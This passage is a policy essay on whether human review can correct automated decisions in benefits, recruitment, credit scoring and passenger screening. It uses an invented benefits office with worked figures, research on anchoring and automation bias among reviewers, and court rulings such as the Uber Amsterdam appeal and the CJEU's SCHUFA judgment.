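One remedy is to help people appeal, through independent advisers or a form that takes five minutes. Suppose this help doubled requests from both wrongly and rightly refused claimants in the invented office. Reviewers would correct 840 refusals instead of 420, but they would need 8,700 hours instead of 4,350, and 2,160 wrong refusals would remain uncorrected.

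Advisers could reduce the review time by telling people with hopeless cases not to proceed. If the advice increased requests only from people who had been wrongly refused, the same 840 corrections would take 6,150 hours. The overturn rate would rise from 29% to 41% with no change in the software, so an office that treated a higher rate as a sign of worse decisions would have a reason not to pay for the advice.

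If every refusal went to a reviewer automatically, the invented office would correct far more mistakes but need nearly fourteen times as many reviews. Medicare Advantage uses a narrower form of automatic referral, in which a case goes to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal.

In the invented office, the narrower version would send a second reviewer the 1,030 refusals that the first reviewers upheld, 180 of them wrong. Even a perfect second reviewer could not help the 2,400 wrongly refused people who never asked for review. But the rule may make the first review more careful. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this is one reason Medicare Advantage insurers overturn more of their refusals than insurers in two other programmes, which have no automatic referral. According to KFF, the 2025 rates were 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47%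 and 43% for the other two. However, the programmes also cover different patients and treatments.

An office could instead refer a refusal for human review when the person probably doesn't know about it, such as when the letter came back undelivered or the person never opened the online notice. Michigan's agency could have done this for people who had stopped using their accounts.

A random audit is the only one of these remedies that can estimate the error rate without reviewing every case. If the invented office drew 400 refusals at random, about 60 would be wrong, and 48 of those would involve people who would never have asked for a review. Auditors who recognised every mistake would estimate that 15% of refusals were wrong, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. If they recognised only 70% of the mistakes, their estimate would be 10.5%, which is too low but far closer to the true rate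 than the 2.1% that appeals reveal. At three hours a case, the audit would take 1,200 hours. The office could audit approvals the same way, and would otherwise have little chance of finding the wrong ones.

A sample this small will often miss a rare fault. If a software error affected 20 of the 20,000 refusals, two out of three such audits would miss all of them. The audit also corrects few cases directly, at most about 60 here, so it is a poor substitute for review on request. The ICO does not accept it as one.

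American agencies have long checked decisions at random. Agarwal and colleagues mention the Labor Department's Denied Claims Accuracy programme, which has examined refused unemployment claims since 2001. They also cite a study by Ames and colleagues of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes about veterans' benefits. The Board checked the quality of a random 5–10% of its draft decisions, but the checks had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back to the Board on appeal.

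Auditors who only reread the file would also miss that the money belonged to the claimant's brother. To find such mistakes, they would have to contact the people in the sample and ask what is missing from the file.

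## How the machine's decision influences the reviewer

Reviewers in the invented benefits office see 600 wrong refusals a year and uphold 180 of them, even though they have the file, three hours per case and the power to change the result. Premise 4 of the argument for later review is that the reviewer can judge the case independently of the machine. If the machine's decision sways her, she may confirm a wrong refusal in good faith, leaving the claimant no better off than someone who never asked for a review.

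The table shows what happens if the same 1,450 people ask for review but the reviewers are better or worse at recognising mistakes.

| Wrong refusals that reviewers recognise (invented office) | Corrected | Wrongly upheld | Overturn rate | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 60 | 37% | 8.1 |
| 70% | 420 | 180 | 29% | 10.4 |
| 40% | 240 | 360 | 17% | 18.1 |

The reviewers who miss most of the mistakes also produce the lowest overturn rate.

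### Five influences

Several things can pull a reviewer towards the first decision, and only some of them are psychological:

- Anchoring: people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, whoever gave it.
- Automation bias: people check an answer less because a machine produced it.
- Status quo bias: people prefer to leave things as they are, even when a change would be better.
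- The case file: the reviewer sees only what the system recorded, so the mistake may be invisible.
- Workplace rules: overturning a decision costs the reviewer more effort or risk than confirming it.

Reviewers may confirm a machine's refusal for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A reviewer who would uphold a colleague's refusal as readily as a computer's is anchored to the first decision, so training on the limits of software won't help her much. If the file omits the decisive fact, even an unbiased reviewer will confirm the refusal.

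Researchers often find it hard to tell anchoring from automation bias. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection regulator, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Doctors received diagnostic advice that was all written by humans but labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but bad advice harmed their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the bad advice simply because they had not yet formed a view.

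### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Most experiments in this field test advice that people receive before they decide. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) came closer to testing review after a decision by asking teachers to reconsider a mark that someone had already given.

The 1,339 participants were working teachers in Greece. Each saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, while others saw one with only one correct part, which deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or to an AI system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought was right.

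When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the correct mark, while those who believed an AI system had given it ended up 1.59 points away. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%, but the researchers emphasise their regression estimate of 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

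The harsh mark corresponds to a wrong refusal and the generous one to a wrong approval, so the AI label weakened correction in the cases where the affected person would ask for a review. But the label was probably not the main problem. The original mark was three points too low, and teachers who attributed it to a colleague still left almost half of that error in place, even though they could almost read the right mark off the list. Every version of the exercise included a mark, so some of the remaining gap may be ordinary disagreement about grading. But Goulas and colleagues found many teachers clustered at the mark they had been shown, as anchoring would predict.

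Younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI mark. An office that assigns its most computer-literate staff to review software decisions might want to check whether they also defer more. However, the students were fictional, so no teacher had to face one who objected to the mark.

### Advice before the decision

In the best-known demonstration of automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

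| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misread more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The gap partly reflects the benefit of correct suggestions, not just the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists used a simulated product.

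Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters if reviewers see an AI system's results before or after making their own judgment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI system's results together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

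When the AI system flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to a judgment before seeing it. The difference was larger for findings that did not need urgent treatment (76% and 65%) and almost disappeared for critical findings (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists took more care over the critical ones.

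Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's result were more accurate than the others when the system was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. On the findings with the clearest correct answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI result was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% of the time when it was correct, compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, and the AI system alone was more accurate than either group. With only 19 participants, the experiment could not reliably detect small differences in accuracy.

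The radiologists who diagnosed first also hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, including only about 5% of those on which they and the AI system initially disagreed. Although they had avoided anchoring on the system's answer, they seemed to be anchored to their own first diagnoses.

The same mechanism probably affects a benefits reviewer who reads a refusal three months later, because she too sees an answer before she has worked out her own. The size of the effect may differ. She has a letter in which the claimant argues against the refusal, and the radiologists had nothing like that for any image. She also sees a higher proportion of mistakes, since 41% of disputed refusals in the invented office are wrong, compared with 30% of the suggestions in the second part of the mammogram experiment. Nor does anyone first show her ten correct decisions to win her trust.

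Other differences make the reviewer's task harder. The refusal has already taken effect, the office has defended it in a formal letter, and changing it means paying arrears. She also seldom finds out when she has upheld a wrong refusal, so she may go on believing that she catches most of them.

### Why confirming is easier

People tend to leave an existing arrangement alone. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) traces the evidence for this status quo bias to an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser with 486 students, and describes a recent replication that found strong support in three of the four scenarios it repeated. Regret may partly explain this bias. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Kirkebøen and others in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing improved the results.

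A person reviewing a machine's decision should show less status quo bias than an official reviewing her own, because she has no earlier judgement to defend. This is a small point in favour of later review when the first decision was automated. But the reviewer may still want to protect her office, and even if she doesn't, its rules may make overturning the decision unattractive.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check suggested figures for companies' carbon dioxide emissions against tables from the companies' reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with this extra task were more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

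The participants were members of the public with little at stake, but their task was similar to a routine file check. If a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a memo and a supervisor's signature to overturn it, the office gives her the same incentive to confirm, probably a stronger one.

Some of the extra work of overturning a decision is unavoidable. In *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a study of appeals on an e-commerce platform, cases that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others. The sample had only 27 cases, 19 of them reversals, and it cannot show whether reviewers investigated more because a case looked strong or found it strong because they investigated more. Either way, a reviewer with a daily quota would fall behind by overturning decisions.

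Blame also discourages reviewers from overturning the machine's decision. Barot points out that if responsibility for a decision rests with the algorithm, a person who departs from it takes on responsibility she could have avoided. A reviewer who upholds a wrong refusal can say the system produced it, but she is responsible for the mistake if she overturns a refusal and the claimant turns out to be dishonest.

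### Reviewers who distrust the machine

People also sometimes ignore software that would have helped them. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Barot summarises, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when the human made up to twice as many errors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

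Courts provide similar evidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases, and several studies in which people often overrode the software. Research by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits.

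Distrusting the machine can make reviewers less accurate. Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) knew that their advice was 85% accurate. When they had a reason to worry about their image, they followed the advice less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2%. A benefits reviewer who sees many wrong refusals in a row might likewise start to overturn correct ones, especially if her colleagues regard confirming a refusal as lazy.

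People who distrust a machine can still be influenced by it, as a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre illustrates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers had already measured, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

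A third of the professionals had no help from a model. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since people were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They did not follow either very closely. When one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, even though following the models would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

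The models still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one. Frequent disagreement with the software therefore does not show that an office's reviewers are judging independently. They may disagree for bad reasons and still be influenced by the software's bias.

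Selective disagreement with an algorithm can work well when people know which decisions to challenge. Tian Lu of Arizona State University studied loan evaluators working with an accurate algorithm. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the evaluators improved results by correcting the relatively few cases the algorithm got wrong, not by disagreeing often. Beck and colleagues found that participants who were sceptical of AI detected more errors and were more accurate than those who favoured automation.

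The contradictory findings make it hard to predict which way a particular reviewer will err. For the claimant, automation bias is the greater danger, but a reviewer who distrusts the software could harm the public by granting claims that fail the legal test. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias only by increasing mistaken distrust.

### What the file leaves out

A reviewer who only rereads the file will miss whatever it omits, as with the claimant who managed her brother's money. Suppose the invented office refuses another claim because the claimant's income in March was £1,900, and the software has no field to record that £1,000 of it was back pay for the previous autumn. If back pay counts towards the months in which the claimant earned it, the refusal is wrong.

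The radiologists studied by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did not improve on average when given AI predictions, but they did improve when given contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. A benefits reviewer has a similar advantage over the software only if somebody supplies the facts the software lacks, and no psychological remedy can substitute for those facts.

The file can also mislead the reviewer by what it emphasises. If "income above limit" appears on the first page and the payslips are at the back, she will probably check whether £1,900 exceeds the limit and may never ask whether £1,900 was March's income.

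### One refusal under two standards of review

Even a reviewer who knows that a refusal is wrong may lack the power to change it. The standard of review determines how much weight she must give the first decision. Under fresh review, which lawyers often call *de novo*, she gives it none. Under a reasonableness standard, she leaves it in place if a reasonable decision-maker could have reached it.

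The invented office refuses a claimant because she missed an interview. The law excuses people who had "good reason". The software treats a reason as good only if a medical certificate arrives within seven days. She stayed home with a feverish child, did not see a doctor, and has a text message from the school asking her to collect him.

In a fresh review, the reviewer reads the message, finds that looking after a sick child is a good reason, and grants the claim. The software's request for a certificate does not affect her decision.

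Another reviewer applies the reasonableness standard to the same case. She might have excused the claimant if the first decision had been hers, but she upholds the refusal because an office may reasonably want medical evidence and none arrived in time. Such standards often limit the reviewer to the evidence available at the time of the first decision, in which case she cannot consider a message that the claimant sent later.

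The standard of review can matter as much as bias. Suppose that 240 of the 600 wrong refusals in the invented office's reviews are so bad that no reasonable official could have made them. A reviewer with perfect judgement who applied the reasonableness standard would correct only those 240. A fresh review by people who miss 60% of the mistakes would correct the same number.

Courts often defer because the first decision-maker had special expertise or saw the witnesses in person. Neither reason holds for software that applies a threshold, so the usual case for deference is weak. Consistency is a better argument for it. If every reviewer decides afresh what counts as a good reason, similar claimants may get different answers, which was Huq's worry about American sentencing. But the office can give reviewers guidance on what counts as a good reason without making them accept the software's decision.

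The law can allow a reviewer to ignore the earlier refusal, but that doesn't guarantee a fresh judgement, because she has still read it. Finland's ban on automated review and the French rule against relying only on the algorithm don't guarantee one either, because a person can copy the machine's answer without obviously breaking either rule.

### Uber's human reviews

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that after its software flagged the drivers, employees investigated before the deactivations became final. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal judges rejected it and dismissed the human reviews as symbolic.

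The drivers said Uber's staff had made the decisions remotely, from an office in Kraków, without hearing from them. If so, the staff had only the records from Uber's own systems. A companion ruling required Uber to give drivers more information about its automated decisions. Without that information, a driver would have struggled to tell any reviewer what the software had got wrong.

The employees became involved before the final decision, so the case is closer to prior review than to review on request. But a court assessing a later review could also ask what the reviewer saw, whether she heard from the person affected, and whether she could have reached a different result.

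It would be much harder to prove that a reviewer who did all of this was biased. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that proving bias requires knowing what the unbiased answer would have been, and that people disagree about this when fairness is involved. It concludes that expert testimony appears to be the only workable method of proof for now. Judges can therefore detect a cursory review more easily than one in which a conscientious reviewer stayed too close to the machine's answer.

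### Giving the reviewer a chance to judge independently

The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has formed a view. This is harder when review happens later, on request. Only people who were refused have much reason to complain, so the reviewer knows the outcome before she opens the file. The office can hide the software's reasons, score and calculations, but it cannot hide the refusal unless it mixes in approved claims and removes the claimants' letters of objection. Removing the letters would deprive the reviewer of the best guide to any mistake.

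A sensible order might be to show her the application, the evidence and the claimant's objection, ask for a provisional decision with reasons, and only then show her the software's reasons. Where she and the software differ, she should have to explain which is right and why. The radiologists' reluctance to revise their first diagnoses suggests that this last step needs some enforcement. Otherwise the office will lose the benefit of the software in cases where it detected something she overlooked.

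Making provisional diagnoses did not noticeably lengthen the radiologists' work, but writing down a provisional decision might lengthen a benefits review. If it added half an hour to each of the 1,450 reviews in the invented office, it would take 725 hours a year. To match the existing reviews' 10.4 hours per correction, it would have to produce about 70 more corrections, by raising the share of mistakes that reviewers recognise from 70% to about 82%. The difference between the two groups of radiologists was smaller than that increase. But the radiologists were choosing among diagnoses for a single image, whereas a benefits reviewer who hasn't yet seen the software's answer may ask a different question.

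Using a different reviewer helps with attachment to one's own decision, but not with anchoring on the machine's. If the office sends the 180 wrongly upheld refusals to a second person who sees the same file and the same conclusion, she is likely to miss many of the same mistakes. Agreement between the two reviewers would be weak evidence that the refusals were right, since the veterinary radiologists agreed with each other more when they had all seen the AI results from the start but were not much more accurate. A second reviewer should therefore see neither the software's reasoning nor the first reviewer's until she has reached her own conclusion.

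New evidence is probably the most valuable addition, because it helps even when nobody is biased. The reviewer should be able to call the claimant, ask the employer for a breakdown of the March payment and accept documents that arrived after the refusal. New evidence also lets her change the outcome without blaming anyone, which may make her less inclined to keep the original decision. However, the claimant must know what to send, and some people will find this harder than others.

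Reviewers also need enough time. Barot reports that people who must decide very quickly follow an algorithm's suggestions closely to save mental effort. But more time does not guarantee more attention. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight overall but also made less effort when the AI system was confident. This drop in effort complicates Dratsch's recommendation, in an article from the Radiological Society of North America, to display the probability of each output. A low probability could prompt a closer look, but a refusal marked "98% certain" may get less scrutiny than one with no figure. When a person reviews an automated decision afterward, it would be safer to reveal the figure only after the reviewer has made a provisional decision.

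Dratsch also wants users to feel accountable for their own decisions. Requiring reasons for confirming a refusal as well as for overturning one would do this without discouraging reversals. The reviewer would have to state which evidence supports the refusal and answer the claimant's main objection, and a supervisor would check both kinds of decision at the same rate. In the invented office, half an hour of writing for each of the 1,030 refusals now upheld would take 515 hours a year. Reviewers could evade the requirement by reusing a standard paragraph, so the supervisor should look for reasons that could apply to any claimant.

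An organisation's priorities may influence a reviewer more than any form does. A benefits office that praises its staff for saving money, for example, is also guiding their decisions. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases.

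An office can measure how much its software influences reviewers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, proposes asking whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The invented office could give one group of reviewers 100 old files with the original refusal and its reasons, and give another group the same files with the refusal and reasons removed. If the first group refused many more, the software would be influencing the reviews. If an audit had already established the right answers for those files, the office would also learn whether that influence made its reviewers' decisions more or less accurate.

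## Automated stages that run before anyone looks

A reviewer in the invented benefits office can overturn a refusal only if the office has issued one. Suppose the office also runs a filter meant to remove duplicate applications before the main software makes a decision. The filter discards 5,000 applications a year, including 1,000 from eligible people who applied only once but share a surname and address with another applicant. The office doesn't write to these people, and it doesn't count the discarded applications among its 100,000 decisions.

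The office now makes 4,000 mistakes a year against eligible people, and its reviewers still correct 420 of them, or 10.5%, down from 14%. The overturn rate remains 29%. A random audit of refusals would still find about 15% of them wrong, because its sample would not include discarded applications.

Premise 5 of the argument for later review is that review covers every automated step that settled the outcome. The duplicate filter is an upstream stage, an automated step that affects a case before the step called the decision. Some upstream stages remove people before they have anything to contest. Others pass on a result, such as a score, that a reviewer may treat as a fact about the person.

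### From CV to shortlist

Recruitment has many automated stages before human review. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a typical process. The employer's system searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and may then score, rank or filter it. An applicant with a high score may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, but the system may reject someone who scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can look at the application.

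Suppose a graduate scheme receives 10,000 applications for 50 places. Its software first parses each CV, which means copying the contents into database fields.

| Stage (invented scheme) | What the software does | Applications left afterwards | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Copies jobs, dates and qualifications into a database | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Scoring | Scores each record and rejects those below a threshold | 4,000 | The number rejected |
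| Ranking | Sorts the remaining records by score | 4,000 | A ranked list, of which recruiters open the top 500 |
| Shortlist | Displays the records and scores | 100 | The applications of those 500 people |

Recruiters read only 400, or about 4%, of the 9,900 applications that miss the shortlist. The software rejects 6,000. The other 3,500 pass the threshold, but nobody opens them, and it is hard to say who or what turned them down.

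One applicant has a CV in two columns, and the parser misses her degree, so her score falls below the threshold. If she asks for a human review, a recruiter who opens only the database record will see no degree and confirm the rejection. The recruiter has to read the CV itself to find the mistake.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Employers most often use automation to filter candidates at an early stage, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

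According to the report's *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025. Most thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use these tools, and they took part voluntarily, so 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for employers in general. The disagreement matters more than the proportion because an employer that believes its software only supports a human decision has no reason to tell candidates they can ask for a review.

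The software's supplier may share that belief. The ICO says that a developer might design a tool to support decisions, and an employer might then use it to make them.

In an example from the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, hiring software sorts candidates by colour. A manager reviews some of the "amber" candidates but rubber-stamps the rejection of the "red" ones. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even though a manager clicked the button. In the same process, a hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgement as a safeguard, because the candidates rejected by the software need it most and are the least likely to get it.

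The ICO's *Key findings* describe a tension between using tools to save time and involving a person in every decision about every candidate at every stage. The tension was most noticeable when employers rejected people. This is probably hard to avoid, since the time saved comes mostly from not reading unsuccessful applications.

### Five complications with several stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale foresaw much of this in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), which identifies five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to processes with several stages.

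A process can have adequate human involvement overall and still be fully automated for some of the people it affects. Suppose the invented benefits office sends every claim from a self-employed person to a caseworker but lets software decide employees' claims. The office could truthfully report that caseworkers decide thousands of claims a year, even though no caseworker decided the claims of employees whom the software refused.

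It can also be unclear which step is the decision. In the graduate scheme it could be the score, the threshold or the recruiter's choice of 100 people. This matters because the legal safeguards apply to a decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, discuss a tool that finds similar past cases for an official who is deciding a welfare claim. The official makes the final choice, but if the tool retrieves mostly refusals, it may heavily influence the outcome. They quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who separates deciding about a person from the stages that prepare or support the decision. That distinction fits ordinary usage, but an institution could exploit it by calling every automated step preparatory.

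Another difficulty is whether a step's potential effects on people can make it significant, or only its actual effects. Suppose the office gives every new claimant a fraud score, and a high score delays payment by six weeks. Most claimants are paid the next day and never notice. The office owes safeguards to everyone it scores if potential effects count, but only to the people whose payments it delays if the effects must be actual. In the second case, it doesn't know who those people are until it has run the software.

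The same decision, such as freezing a bank account, can be serious for some people and trivial for others. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's draft guidance encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone in such cases, unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart.

An early step can also rule out an outcome that a person could otherwise have chosen. The hiring manager in the invented graduate scheme may consider 100 people with great care, but she can't choose the applicant whose degree went missing. The law firm Browne Jacobson claims in *Algorithms in the hiring room* that some employers let an algorithm reject candidates at the testing stage and then invite them to a video interview anyway. If so, those candidates could reasonably believe that somebody was still considering them.

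Binns and Veale's remaining concern is that attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. In content moderation, for example, software makes two choices before a moderator sees a post, as Austin Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. The software picks out the suspicious posts, then determines which to remove at once and which to send to a person. A regulator could improve the moderators' training and working hours without affecting either choice.

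Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated steps shape the options from which the final decision-maker chooses. She gives the example of software that estimates how much someone is willing to pay. A person may later use the estimate in a decision about insurance, housing or credit, and because a person made that decision, the rules on automated decisions don't cover the estimate.

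Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases, and two years later the EU's Court of Justice had to decide one such case.

### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked to see her data and to have allegedly incorrect entries erased. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

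OQ could therefore have asked both the lender and SCHUFA without learning much from either. The lender made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said that it hadn't decided anything.

The Court closed this gap in December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) interprets "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The effect on the borrower was significant because lenders drew strongly on the score. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

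The Court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as only preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would then owe the borrower no explanation of the logic involved, and the bank generally couldn't supply one. Companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

As a result, SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce such scores, and must provide the safeguards that come with it. A borrower can then contest the score itself and ask for a person at SCHUFA to review it, which is much more useful than asking a bank employee to reconsider a number she can't explain. National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* notes that the court in Wiesbaden had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated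 the use of scores but not their creation.

Not every upstream stage counts as a decision under the ruling. In the invented graduate scheme, a score that automatically rejects 6,000 people seems to satisfy the Court's test easily, but a score that a recruiter reads alongside the CV and often disregards probably does not. The case of the 3,500 people whose applications nobody opened is less clear, because their scores determined their position on the list, but they would have had a chance if the recruiters had read further.

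Before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer argued for reading Article 22 broadly enough to cover recommendations that lead to a particular result. They acknowledged the objection that this would make the word "solely" redundant, since the article would apply even when a person made the final decision. The Court partly avoided this objection by requiring the score to play a determining role. It did not have to say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it, because the banks in this case almost always followed the score.

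### Who sees a loan application

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens inside the banks. The researchers, mainly at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, held a roundtable and interviewed 19 experts about German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Ten of the experts worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and staff from SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

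In the process they describe, the bank's system combines its own data with an outside credit score and displays a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so she passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

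Züger and colleagues regard the yellow light as good practice, and it does send uncertain cases to skilled people. But it can't send them cases that the software gets wrong with high confidence. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system took into account only his lack of income and would always have produced a negative result.

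He was fortunate to have an adviser who understood his situation and could overrule the system. Another interviewee recalled approving a home loan for parents on parental leave by processing the whole application manually. Banks allow such exceptions, which the researchers think probably prevented inappropriate outcomes. Human discretion can also hurt applicants, as when a credit department turns down a sound business because another firm in the same sector once defaulted.

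The adviser also helps the applicant enter the right information. Online forms may have no free-text field for circumstances that their designers didn't expect. As more people apply online without help, the applicant may become the only person involved before the system produces its result. If she enters the severance payment in the wrong box, or finds no box for it, nobody at the bank will know there is anything to correct.

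The study relies on interviews, so it can't show how often advisers overrule a red light. The experts it quotes tended to stress that people make the decisions, but the referring court in the SCHUFA case found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. Both may be right if advisers help mainly with unusual cases, or with applicants whose scores aren't especially low.

### Passengers who are flagged and passengers who are missed

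*Ligue des droits humains* concerned another kind of upstream stage, the processing of passenger name records, which are the booking data that airlines hold. EU law requires member states to process these records to find terrorists and serious criminals. In June 2022 the Court of Justice held that member states must limit these processing powers to what is strictly necessary (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

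If the automated search produces a match, the authorities must have a person review it individually, according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court added that member states must set clear, precise and objective criteria that enable officials to verify a match. When the administrative procedure is over, the person affected must also be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

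These requirements address two weaknesses of human review discussed earlier. An official with objective criteria can check the match against them rather than rely only on her own impression, and a traveller who learns the relevant facts knows better what to contest.

The duty applies only to people whom the software flags. If it fails to match a dangerous passenger, no official examines his record, he is unlikely to complain, and the public bears the risk. For the individual traveller, though, the rule puts human review in the right place, because the match is what can harm her.

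Recruitment software harms people by leaving them out. If the invented graduate scheme copied the passenger rule literally and had a person check everyone the software selected, little would change, because recruiters already read the applications at the top of the list. A rule with the same purpose would require a person to check every result that counts against someone, which would mean reading the 6,000 applications the software rejected and perhaps the 3,500 that nobody opened. Passenger matches are presumably a much smaller share of the total, so it is easier to require human review of all of them.

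### A Finnish statement that feeds a later decision

Finland's automated employment statements are an example of an upstream stage that the law recognises and regulates. The software issues a statement when someone starts or ends a job search, and the body that pays unemployment benefit later relies on it.

The jobseeker can ask for reconsideration of the statement but can appeal only against the benefit decision. According to the KEHA Centre, she must first request an appealable decision from the benefit payer on any part of her claim that it has not accepted. She can then appeal to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and, if still dissatisfied, to the Insurance Court.

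This arrangement is defensible because a statement that makes no difference to anyone's benefit isn't worth an appeal, and separate appeals at every stage could make the process much slower. But the jobseeker may go without money while she waits for a decision she can appeal. She also has to work out that the mistake is in the statement. If she argues only about the benefit payer's calculation, the appeal may not cover the automated step that went wrong.

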